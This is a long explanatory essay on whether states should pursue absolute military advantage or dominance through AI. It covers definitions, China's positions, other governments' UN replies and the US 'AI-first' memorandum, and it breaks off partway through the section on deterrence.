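# Should states seek absolute military advantage through AI? Invasion, hegemony and arms races

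## What absolute advantage, hegemony and an arms race mean here

Governments, military planners and scholars disagree about how much military superiority a state should seek through artificial intelligence (AI). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), called on countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". In January the US Secretary of War ordered the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, to "accelerate America's Military AI Dominance".

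The phrases sound like opposites and may be, but the Chinese ministry did not say when an advantage becomes absolute, and a state can lead the world in military AI without having anything its rivals could not counter. English translations of the objection also differ. When Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, repeated it on 11 March 2026, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World (2026) reported that he opposed "absolute military dominance", while the news service MLex, in *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026), gave the phrase as "absolute military superiority". We cannot tell from the English wording exactly what China objects to, so the terms need to be defined first.

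### Degrees of superiority

*Absolute military advantage* means military superiority so great that rivals have no effective defence or reply. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares it to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, although smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped the Spaniards. Chinese officials use similar language about matters other than AI. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, they accused "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" by expanding its armaments. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) interprets this as aimed at the United States.

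*Military AI dominance* is the stated US aim of leading all rivals in the military use of AI. Victorian Britain had a comparable aim at sea. From 1889, its policy was to keep a navy at least as strong as the next two combined. This gave Britain command of the sea routes, but not the means to defeat Germany or Russia on land by itself.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is far more than that. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term for an actor's ability to secure its preferred outcomes by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. No state has had this. Rome came closest in its own region, but it never subdued Parthia and its supremacy ended. Patell and Guest doubt that AI could give any actor such a position.

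These terms belong on a ladder, which runs from a single useful tool to control of the world.

| Level of advantage | What the state can do | Example without AI | What AI might supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better tool | Perform one military task faster or more accurately than rivals | The Allied shell fuse of 1943 that sensed a nearby aircraft | Software that picks out targets in drone footage |
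| A lasting lead in one field | Stay ahead for years at sea, in the air or in cyberspace | The Royal Navy for most of the nineteenth century | Cyber operations that rivals cannot match |
| Victory in any conventional war | Defeat any opponent that does not resort to nuclear weapons | The United States after 1991 comes closest | Advanced drones, or a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure |
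| Disarming a nuclear rival | Destroy or block so much of an arsenal that the attacker could bear the retaliation | Perhaps the United States in the 1950s, when few Soviet weapons could reach it | Sensors that find every submarine and mobile launcher, or a near-perfect missile defence |
| Permanent control of world affairs | Impose its will on all other states, indefinitely | None | A superintelligence whose lead over rival systems keeps growing |

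The widest gap on the ladder lies between winning conventional wars and disarming a nuclear rival. The obstacle is *second-strike capability*, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Submarines are the standard example, and an OpenAI paper on international security notes that their deterrent value depends on how hard they are to detect. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) defines mutual assured destruction as the situation in which both sides recognise that each has such forces. To escape it, an attacker must carry out an almost completely successful *counterforce* strike, one aimed at the enemy's weapons. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of 300 warheads would leave 15. Sam Winter-Levy and his co-author argued in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that even a 95 per cent effective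 first strike would not bring dominance.

The size of a state's military advantage also depends on its opponent. The ability to win any conventional war may be enough for absolute advantage over a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. On that reading, the largest powers already hold absolute advantage over dozens of small states without AI, although Vietnam and Afghanistan show that defeating an army does not always end a conflict. Being able to win a conventional war gives a state much less advantage over a nuclear power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a decisive military advantage over such a power would have to undermine its ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

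People who argue about "advantage" often mean different levels of it. Katzke and Futerman quote both Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner in support of the same argument for racing. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to achieve "robust military superiority", which could mean no more than winning conventional wars. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the holders of superintelligence to "wield complete dominance" over everyone else. The technical term "decisive strategic advantage" has also been defined in different ways. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says that a state has this advantage once it can disarm all other nuclear states at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. Under this definition the advantage can be temporary, whereas Patell and Guest require it to be permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid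 the confusion by using two terms: "subnuclear dominance" for a state that can subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence still holds, and "strategic monopoly" for one that has overturned it.

The two official phrases may also refer to different things. The first projects the Department of War ordered under the heading of dominance include drone swarms, battle management software, combat simulation and AI tools for office staff. Each is a better tool or at most a contribution to a lead in one field. China's ministry accepts that countries will develop advanced weapons and strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities". An American officer could defend all of those projects and a Chinese diplomat could condemn any attempt to disarm China's nuclear forces without contradicting each other. The harder disagreement is over where a long series of such projects leads.

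### Having an advantage and using it

*Forgoing advantage* means choosing not to acquire overwhelming military superiority. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting their defences against each other's missiles, which left both open to retaliation. *Restraint in use* means choosing not to threaten other states' survival, even when one has the superiority to do so. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them against the Soviet Union, though its small stockpile may explain this just as well as moral objections do.

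In 2021, China's ministry called on states to refrain from seeking absolute advantage and demanded that military AI never serve "to start a war or pursue hegemony". The first request concerns what states acquire, and the second concerns what they do afterwards, so a government could grant one and refuse the other. Patell and Guest examine a version of this in which the United States keeps developing powerful AI but tries to convince its adversaries that it would never use the result to undermine another country's very survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling".

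A state that survives may still have to act on a stronger state's terms. *Hegemony* is the position of a state strong enough to set the terms on which other states act, whether or not it conquers them. During the Cold War, Finland lived beside a hegemon, the Soviet Union. It kept its parliament, market economy and independence, but its governments avoided foreign policies that Moscow would not tolerate. Nuclear weapons do not rule out this kind of pressure. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that deterrence "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion".

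*Invasion* is the seizure of territory by force. Chinese officials list it separately from hegemony. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) that AI not become a tool for "launching an invasion and pursuing hegemony". In its white paper on arms control, China pledges that it "will never seek hegemony or expansion", as Asia News Network reported in *China releases white paper on arms control in new era* (2025). The ministry also speaks of "cyber hegemony", which does not involve seizing territory.

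International law prohibits invasion for conquest but only some forms of hegemony. Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, member states must refrain from the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The Charter's main exceptions are self-defence and action that the Security Council authorises. An invasion for conquest is therefore illegal whatever weapons the invader uses, and the UN General Assembly, in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), affirmed that the Charter applies to military AI. A hegemon breaks Article 2(4) if it extracts obedience by threatening to attack, but generally not if it gets its way through trade, money or influence operations, although other rules of international law may apply.

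In 1986, the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States that no general rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself, apart from limits the state has accepted. China's request about absolute advantage would therefore go beyond existing law, while its request about invasion restates it.

### Stability, arms races and war

*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up arms quickly. The Cold War came close to this at times in its later decades, because neither side could hope to destroy the other's submarines. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that war remains possible in a stable situation, but only as a deliberate choice. In his account, stability also depends on what states perceive, so a state can be unsettled by the belief that a rival has an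 AI weapon capable of disarming it, even if no such weapon exists.

In a *security dilemma*, what one state does to be safer makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) made this point about cyberspace, saying that "pursuing absolute security will only bring absolute insecurity." An *arms race* is the build-up that follows when rivals keep responding to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. The ministry also uses the term for outer space, where it regards an arms race as the gravest threat to security. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy envoy to the UN, gave avoiding an arms race as a reason for caution over military AI, according to the Straits Times article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

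How dangerous an arms race becomes depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how hard it is to take territory or destroy forces compared with protecting them. On the Western Front in 1915, trenches, barbed wire and machine guns made ground far easier to hold than to take. A new weapon can shift the balance towards either offence or defence.

*Preventive war* is war waged to keep a rival from growing stronger. It differs from pre-emption, which answers an attack thought to be imminent. Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, though historians dispute how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of preventive thinking from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it could grow too strong, and in the early 1960s the US government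 seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

Such thinking often stems from a *commitment problem*, which arises when a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. Before 1914 Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards its western border. German generals expected to be outmatched within a few years, and no Russian promise about how the tsar would behave by then could have reassured them. Patell and Guest think AI makes this problem worse, because a penalty that looks large enough today to keep a government to its word might look trivial to a state that AI had made vastly richer and stronger.

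### Present military AI and superintelligence

Armed forces already use AI for many tasks, many of which don't directly involve weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, surveys these uses for the UN's disarmament research institute. Intelligence staff use machine learning to search satellite images, sensor data and intercepted communications for patterns that human analysts might miss. Commanders use decision-support software to analyse targets and compare possible plans. AI lets drones continue a task after they lose contact with their operators, and it helps cyber units defend and attack networks. Supply officers use it to predict when equipment will fail. The US military used AI extensively in its offensives against Venezuela and Iran, according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper cited by TRT World.

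These systems have narrow strengths. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that a system that passes its tests in a desert may perform less well in snow, and that relevant military data are often scarce or biased. Horowitz finds that the adoption of AI in nuclear forces is too recent for anyone to measure its effect on stability. His analysis covers only algorithms that perform a specific task, not systems that could follow broad instructions and solve new problems on their own.

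Other writers start from *superintelligence*, which Horowitz leaves aside. The term means AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons design and military planning. No state has such a system, and there is no real precedent for it outside AI. The most important route to it for this dispute is an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving their successors. The closest physical analogy is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split.

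*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers in AI dominance expect a lead in AI to become world power. They argue that once AI systems can do most AI research, the number and talent of human researchers no longer limit its pace. The developer with the best systems then improves them fastest, so a small lead widens until nobody can close it. The leader applies the same research capacity to weapons and mass production, and eventually can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. The argument also assumes that the leader keeps control of its superintelligence, since no state wins if no government controls the system.

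Arguments about AI and military advantage assume different levels of technology. Arguments for or against better targeting or a lead in drones can rest on present systems and their likely successors. Permanent control of world affairs requires superintelligence and probably an intelligence explosion. Disarming a nuclear rival falls in between. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make it feasible, while sceptics reply that even very capable AI would have to overcome too many separate obstacles.

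### The positions and the questions that divide them

China says that no state should seek absolute military advantage through AI. The United States holds that it should lead every rival in military AI, and defenders of this aim think falling behind is more dangerous than pursuing it. Hendrycks and colleagues represent a third group that accepts competition in military AI but wants no state to reach a strategic monopoly. They expect rivals to deter any attempt by threatening to sabotage the AI project behind it.

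These positions differ on five questions. Could AI enable a state to defeat a nuclear-armed rival, or will second-strike forces survive anything AI makes possible? Does AI make invasion easier or favour the defender? Does the pursuit of advantage lead to arms races and war? What would a state with overwhelming superiority do with it? Could other states believe a promise of restraint and verify that it was being kept? Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, someone who thinks a disarming strike is impossible may still oppose pursuing the ability to launch one, because a frightened rival could start a preventive war over a weapon that would never have worked.

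## The case that states should not seek absolute military advantage through AI

The call for states to forgo absolute military advantage through AI comes mainly from China, which has repeated it in several forms since December 2021. Chinese officials usually give only a few words of explanation. The full argument for it takes longer to set out, and people who distrust the Chinese government could still accept it.

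### How the Chinese wording changed

| Date | Occasion | On superiority | On its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Position paper for a UN weapons convention | States should refrain from seeking absolute military advantage | Military AI must never serve to start a war or pursue hegemony |
| February 2023 | Summit on responsible military AI in The Hague | States should oppose the search for absolute military advantage through AI | States should oppose the search for hegemony through AI |
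| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | No request; asks only for prudence in military AI | States should not use AI to interfere in other countries' affairs |
| April 2025 | Submission to the UN Secretary-General | States should refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through AI | AI must not become a tool for invasion and hegemony |
| November 2025 | White paper on arms control | "A certain country" seeks "absolute strategic superiority" | China "will never seek hegemony or expansion" |
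| March 2026 | Remarks by the defence ministry's spokesman | Opposes absolute military dominance, or superiority, depending on the translation | Humans must keep control of military AI |

The 2021 paper went to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs linked the pursuit of absolute advantage to strategic miscalculation, lost trust between governments, escalating conflicts and damage to the global strategic balance. The ministry also opposed using "advantages in AI technology" to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, an objection that applies even to leads much smaller than an absolute one.

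At the Hague summit, Tan Jian, the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands, made both requests together. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced that October, was milder on military matters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later summarised the military part as a call for all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible.

In April 2025 the ministry repeated its request that states not seek absolute military advantage, but qualified it. In 2021 it had mentioned "legitimate defense capabilities" only in its paragraph on war and hegemony. In 2025 it began the sentence on absolute advantage by allowing states to strengthen their legitimate defences, and in the same sentence asked them not to undermine "the legitimate security interests of others". This is the closest the Chinese texts come to defining absolute advantage. It suggests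 that an advantage becomes absolute when it leaves other states unable to protect themselves, though the ministry does not say so outright.

The ministry also replaced "start a war" with "launching an invasion", which seems narrower, since a state can also start a war with a missile strike or a blockade. The UN's translation of the Chinese text, which appears in the UN Secretary-General's report of June 2025, says "invading other countries". Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, and a Chinese law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" to stop its secession. Chinese officials could therefore argue that their own request doesn't cover an attack on Taiwan.

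The same translators wrote "superiority" where the ministry's English has "advantage". The Chinese word *youshi* can mean either, so this difference does not point to a change of policy. The defence ministry's remarks in March 2026 followed the US military's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran, but the request was by then more than four years old, so it did not begin as a reply to those operations.

### The argument in steps

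Put together from these texts, with the missing steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A state with absolute military advantage leaves other states without an effective defence, so their security depends on its goodwill.
2. Governments that see such an advantage coming will build up their own forces, take greater risks or misjudge what the leading state intends.
3. These reactions damage the balance between the major powers and the trust that helps them to manage crises.
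4. A state that does gain the advantage will be tempted to attack others or dictate to them.
5. States should not impose these dangers on others if they can defend themselves in some other way.
6. Therefore states, and the major powers above all, should forgo absolute military advantage.

The claim that states should not impose such dangers is a moral one. The rest of the argument depends on what weapons can do and how governments behave, so evidence could count against it.

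If one state had an absolute military advantage, others would, almost by definition, depend on its goodwill. Good intentions help only while they last, and a new president or party leader would inherit the same weapons. It is still unclear whether AI can produce such an advantage. The Stanley Center (2020), a US policy foundation, reports the view of an analyst named Fu that a country ahead in AI technology will soon have "an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield". If Fu is right, governments have reason to worry about even ordinary leads. But earlier weapons often gave only a short lead. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany began building comparable ships the next year. If military AI spreads as fast, states could not gain the absolute advantage that China is asking them not to seek.

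One state's military superiority can provoke a dangerous reaction from another, as it did in 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear weapons that could reach the other, but the United States had many times more. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to narrow that gap and partly to protect Cuba from an American invasion. The crisis that followed brought the two countries close to nuclear war. One case cannot show how often superiority provokes such a reaction, and the American lead in 1962 was large but not absolute.

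It is less obvious that such reactions destroy the balance, because a rival's build-up can also restore it. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and the two were negotiating limits. So the argument needs the more specific claim that the years before the rival catches up are dangerous. The leader may want to act before its advantage shrinks, and the rival may gamble because it expects to lose.

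The historical record is mixed on whether overwhelming military advantage tempts states to use it. In 416 BC Athens demanded that the much weaker island of Melos submit, and when the Melians refused, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. The United States, by contrast, did not use its atomic monopoly against the Soviet Union after 1945. China's ministry makes no argument about temptation and only asks states not to use AI for war or hegemony, although there would be little need to ask if powerful states always behaved well.

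A government could also dispute the moral claim by arguing that its first duty is to its own citizens and that no foreign government has a right to be able to kill them. Opponents of seeking absolute advantage would answer that the same reasoning entitles every rival to seek supremacy, which they cannot all have.

The case against seeking absolute military advantage includes two independent arguments. The first is that frightened rivals may react dangerously, even if the leading state has purely defensive aims. The second is that a state that has won supremacy may abuse it, even if nobody resisted its rise. One of these dangers remains whether or not rivals respond. An effective response keeps the leader from dominating them but may bring on an arms race or a war, while failing to respond avoids the race but leaves them at the leader's mercy. A supporter of dominance therefore has to believe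 either that a state can gain overwhelming power without provoking a disaster and will then use it well, or that every alternative is worse.

This argument does not show that a country should give up the pursuit unilaterally. If it stopped while its rival carried on, the rival might gain the superiority that the argument is meant to prevent. China addresses its texts to "all countries", so it is asking for general restraint. An American official who fears a Chinese lead can therefore accept every step of the argument and still refuse to stop first.

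### What other governments told the United Nations

In early 2025 the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. Thirty-one states, not including the United States, replied by the April deadline. Of these, only China asked states to forgo absolute military advantage. The Secretary-General's report includes China's request almost word for word, but introduces it with "The view was expressed", whereas it attributes more widely shared concerns to "several States".

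More states support parts of the argument than support its conclusion. Greece warned that states' efforts "to maintain military superiority" could fuel an arms race full of secrecy and suspicion. Indonesia feared that AI would worsen imbalances in military power "through technological superiority". Argentina and Mexico worried about technological gaps between states. Even the United Kingdom, a close American ally, wrote that a rush for strategic advantage could lead countries to use AI in ways unacceptable on legal, ethical or safety grounds, though its concern was with haste rather than superiority as such.

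Pakistan came closest to making the whole case. It argued that "the race for decisive advantage" could make states more willing to use AI-enabled weapons and so lower the threshold for armed conflict. It also feared that AI-assisted intelligence would give governments "a false sense of confidence" when they consider strikes on an enemy's second-strike forces. On this view, a disarming strike can be dangerous even if it would fail, because a government might trust its software's assessment and attempt the strike.

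Pakistan proposes a narrower remedy than China does. It wants the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, to consider banning the use of AI to target nuclear command systems and limiting AI capabilities that could initiate pre-emptive strikes. These rules would be easier to apply than a ban on any advantage above a certain size, because they specify what is forbidden. Pakistan has its own interest in them because its main adversary, India, has nuclear weapons and larger conventional forces.

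India did not mention superiority in its reply. It wanted any regulation to focus on the uses of AI rather than the technology, and it invoked the right of self-defence. Russia often sides with China on arms control, but here it saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions or prohibitions on AI-based weapons. Russia could have held that position and still promised restraint voluntarily, but it did not.

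The replies from small states do not show support for China's request, even though these states have the most to fear from a dominant power. Singapore called international institutions and laws critical to the survival of small states and warned of escalation and miscalculation, but it did not mention superiority either. El Salvador was more concerned with getting the expertise to take part in the debate. Lithuania argued against excessive restrictions on military AI, "especially if irresponsible States refuse to accept any such constraints". Finland, which has fewer than six million people and a long border with Russia, observed that a technological edge "can also compensate for numerical inferiority".

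A country in Finland's position may want the best military AI it can get, even though it could never hope to dominate its neighbour. Germany is also examining how AI could give its armed forces "superiority in terms of information, decision-making and effectiveness". These aims would conflict with a rule against seeking any advantage, but probably not with one against seeking absolute advantage.

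Diplomats wrote these replies, so they are evidence of what governments will say in public, not of whether superiority causes arms races. The discussion has continued slowly. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026.

### When is an advantage absolute?

Vague rules can work, although the lack of a threshold in China's wording is a serious objection, because it allows each government to condemn its rival's programmes and excuse its own. The laws of war forbid attacks that would cause civilian harm "excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. Nobody has put a number on "excessive", but military lawyers have applied the word for decades and international judges have tried commanders under it. They can do so because some cases are clear.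 If "absolute" also has clear cases, states could build on those.

The exemption for legitimate defence makes the task harder, because almost every government describes its forces as defensive. Ukraine told the Secretary-General that it develops and uses military AI "exclusively to strengthen its defence capabilities". Russia, which had invaded Ukraine, referred in its own reply to "the legitimate defence interests of States". But China limits the exemption in its 2025 wording by also asking states to respect the legitimate security of others, which would rule out a defence that left another country unable to protect itself.

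A national missile shield is worth much more to a state that attacks first than to one that waits, even though it looks purely defensive because it destroys only missiles already in flight. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the shield stops nine out of ten. If the rival fired them all in a first strike, about 30 would get through, which would be a catastrophe. But if the shielded state struck first and destroyed nine-tenths of the warheads on the ground, the rival could fire only 30 in reply, and about three would get through. Three nuclear explosions would still be terrible, but a reckless government might accept that risk.

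Whether the shield amounts to an absolute advantage depends on the rival and on the shield owner's other weapons. A shield that could stop a handful of North Korean missiles would barely affect Russia, which has thousands of warheads. China has several hundred, so its officials might reasonably fear a medium-sized shield that Russia could ignore.

Reliable submarine tracking raises a different problem, because tracking harms nobody by itself and a navy may want it simply to protect its own ships. Yet Indonesia, in its reply to the Secretary-General, named anti-submarine sensing among the capabilities that may directly affect the strategic balance. Britain relies on four submarines for its nuclear deterrent and normally has one on patrol. An enemy that could track and sink that boat while destroying the others in port could disarm Britain. Disarming the United States or Russia would be much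 harder, because they also have land-based missiles and bombers. Submarine tracking therefore breaks the rule only as part of a larger force, and a state that completes such a force by adding tracking may be able to say truthfully that it has only improved its sensors.

A tenfold lead in drones sounds the most lopsided of the three but may matter least. It would not stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. It could be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons, unless that country had cheap countermeasures such as jamming. A small state with ten times as many drones as the large army on its border might only have evened the odds. The ratio alone is therefore a poor measure of military advantage. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, so a rule against leads of this kind might well bind China first.

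These cases suggest a usable test of whether a state's forces, taken together, could remove another state's ability to retaliate or defend itself. China would still face an awkward choice about what the rule protects. If it protects only nuclear retaliation, it is fairly precise but offers nothing directly to the more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons. If it also protects the ability to resist a conventional attack, it would do more for a country like Vietnam, but the United States and China are probably both in breach already, with or without AI. It is unclear from the Chinese texts of 2021 and 2025 which version China means. That may be one reason small states have not taken up the request, although they do not discuss it in their replies to the Secretary-General.

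### China's own military AI

Critics of China's position also point out that its armed forces have ambitious plans for AI. *Intelligentization* is the Chinese term for bringing AI and other advanced technologies into the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Euronews (2026) traces the policy through a 2017 plan for China to reach "world-leading levels" in AI by 2030 and a 2019 military strategy in which the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Xi made the aim more specific in a 2022 speech.

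According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Chinese government and its strategists are confident that AI could help the PLA match or even surpass American military power. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

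This evidence does not prove hypocrisy, because a Chinese general could consistently want his country to be first and believe that no country should be able to disarm another. But the distinction is hard to keep in practice. If Fu is right that a lead in AI quickly turns into overwhelming advantage, a government that aims only for the lead may gain that advantage without having planned to. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes the American and Chinese militaries as seeking "a disruptive, or even decisive, advantage" and warns that the competition could lead to compromises on the technology's safety.

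Outsiders can't settle the matter by inspecting what China has built. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a US congressional commission that China's military applications of AI are "still shrouded in secrecy". Secrecy is common in military programmes and isn't necessarily sinister, but it leads American planners to prepare for the worst, which encourages the miscalculation that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned about in 2021.

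Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept a small arsenal when it could probably have built a larger one. The arsenal has since grown quickly, from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, according to US Department of Defense estimates. Some analysts think China is guarding against American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. If so, it is responding to another state's superiority, as the argument for forgoing advantage predicts. Others suspect that China wants a stronger nuclear force so that it can threaten its neighbours with less fear of American intervention. Either way, China is not seeking absolute advantage over the United States, whose arsenal is still several times larger.

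### Whether a self-interested speaker weakens the argument

The rule suits a country that is behind. In 2021 the ministry also asked states to "remove man-made barriers" in science and technology, after Washington had restricted sales of chip technology to several Chinese companies. If the United States had agreed to everything in that paper, it would have slowed its own military use of AI while giving China easier access to the technology.

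People can be right about a policy that benefits them. Weak states have always had more reason than strong ones to favour a ban on conquest, but that does not make the ban any worse. The leading state may also have a selfish reason to accept restraint, because leads come to an end. A rule that restrained the United States in 2026 would protect it if China were ahead in 2036.

China's interest in the matter even makes its statements useful evidence on whether rivals would respond to a bid for absolute superiority. That depends partly on what China would do, and Chinese officials say publicly that they would feel threatened. They may be exaggerating to discourage the United States, but a government that has roughly tripled its nuclear arsenal in a few years clearly has the means to respond.

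Self-interest does more to weaken the practical conclusion. The United States would be safer after forgoing absolute advantage only if China did the same, and a country that supports the rule because it is behind may stop supporting it once it is ahead. China's support would be more convincing if it accepted the rule where doing so would be to its own disadvantage, for example by proposing limits on military drones or a definition of absolute advantage that covered its superiority over its neighbours. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs offered neither in its 2025 submission. An American official could accept that everyone would be safer if no state had an absolute advantage, and still doubt that China would keep to the rule once it was strong enough to break it.

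## The case for seeking military AI dominance

American officials who doubt that China would keep to a rule of restraint can instead try to stay ahead of China and everyone else. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, sent his commanders and senior staff a memorandum on how to do this. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the department issued two related memoranda the same day, and Hegseth gave a speech on the subject on 12 January.

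Hegseth spends only a few lines on why the United States should dominate. Others have made four fuller arguments, each for a different degree of superiority.

### The memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth took the aim from President Trump's Executive Order 14179, which covers American AI in general, and applied it to war. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI, for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, Trump signed the order on 23 January 2025 and cancelled earlier AI policies, saying they held American developers back.

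He expects AI to redefine military affairs within a decade, and writes that "this transformation is a race", driven by the pace of commercial AI. He believes the United States already leads and must extend its lead. He says its advantages include computing power, strong AI companies, deep capital markets and two decades of data from real operations that no other military can copy. He wants the department to become "AI-first", which means redesigning its procedures as if today's AI had existed when officers first wrote them.

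Hegseth ordered seven Pace-Setting Projects. Each has a single leader, who must show the deputy secretary progress every month. The units or offices that were to use the results had six months to give a first demonstration.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology experts try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help commanders to manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
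| Ender's Foundry | Better combat simulations keep American forces ahead of opponents that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Engineers turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Planners replace fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Three million military and civilian staff get access to leading AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Staff work out a fast, secure method of building AI agents for office work |

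Only Project Grant concerns deterrence directly, and Hegseth describes it in one line. He does not explain "dynamic pressure", which could mean moving ships or holding exercises and then using AI to measure how a rival reacts.

Hegseth's rule throughout is that "speed wins". He wants the military to be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in a statute. New contracts must allow "any lawful use", so that AI companies cannot add their own restrictions.

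Hegseth also writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he estimates neither risk. He does not say whether "alignment" has its AI research meaning, making systems do what people intend, or the other meaning officials use, getting offices to agree. A force that fields unreliable software this year could be weaker than one that fields reliable software next year. Hegseth would probably answer that soldiers find faults sooner by using a system than by waiting for it, since he asks for operators' feedback within days.

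Hegseth does not claim that AI will let the United States disarm a nuclear rival or rule other countries. He does not mention China, nuclear weapons or superintelligence in the memorandum. But he refers to further work in classified annexes, so the seven public projects may not be the most ambitious.

### Technology in place of numbers

The United States has used technology to make up for smaller numbers since the 1950s, in what American officials later called offset strategies. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons because matching the Soviet army in Europe soldier for soldier would have cost too much. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal, so Defence Secretary Harold Brown and his head of research, William Perry, funded stealth aircraft, sensors and guided weapons. American forces used them against Iraq in 1991. In 2014 Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced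 a third offset strategy, aimed mainly at China and Russia and centred on AI and autonomous systems.

American planners intended the first two offsets to convince the Soviet Union that its larger army could not win a war in Europe, which didn't require being able to conquer the country. Neither offset gave the United States a permanent lead. China now has large numbers of precise missiles of its own, which is partly why Hagel wanted a third offset.

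### Superiority as a deterrent

The oldest argument for superiority is that it prevents war. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* links AI to Hegseth's priority of "reestablishing deterrence". Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, says that carrying out the strategy is essential to keeping "air and space dominance".

Military AI is supposed to deter invasion by lowering the attacker's chance of winning. Suppose a government values a neighbouring island at 100 and expects a war over it to cost 30. If it has an even chance of winning, its expected gain is 50, so an attack looks worthwhile. If the defenders then acquire AI-guided drones and missiles that cut the attacker's chance to one in five, the expected gain falls to 20, which is less than the cost, and the government does not attack.

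A clear imbalance may also prevent wars that start from miscalculation. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two governments disagree about which of them is stronger. If both governments know who would win, the weaker one has more reason to settle.

However, weaker states have attacked stronger ones. China sent its army against American forces in Korea in 1950, when the United States had atomic bombs and China had none. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, six years after Israel had defeated them in the Six-Day War. Egypt's leaders knew that they could not conquer Israel, but they found the existing situation intolerable and thought that a limited success would change it. The calculation above leaves out the harm a government expects from not fighting, and a government that expects great harm may attack even with poor odds.

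A rival may also attack early because it expects its odds to get worse. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that democracies need enough power to deter aggression. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing "like a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which said China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

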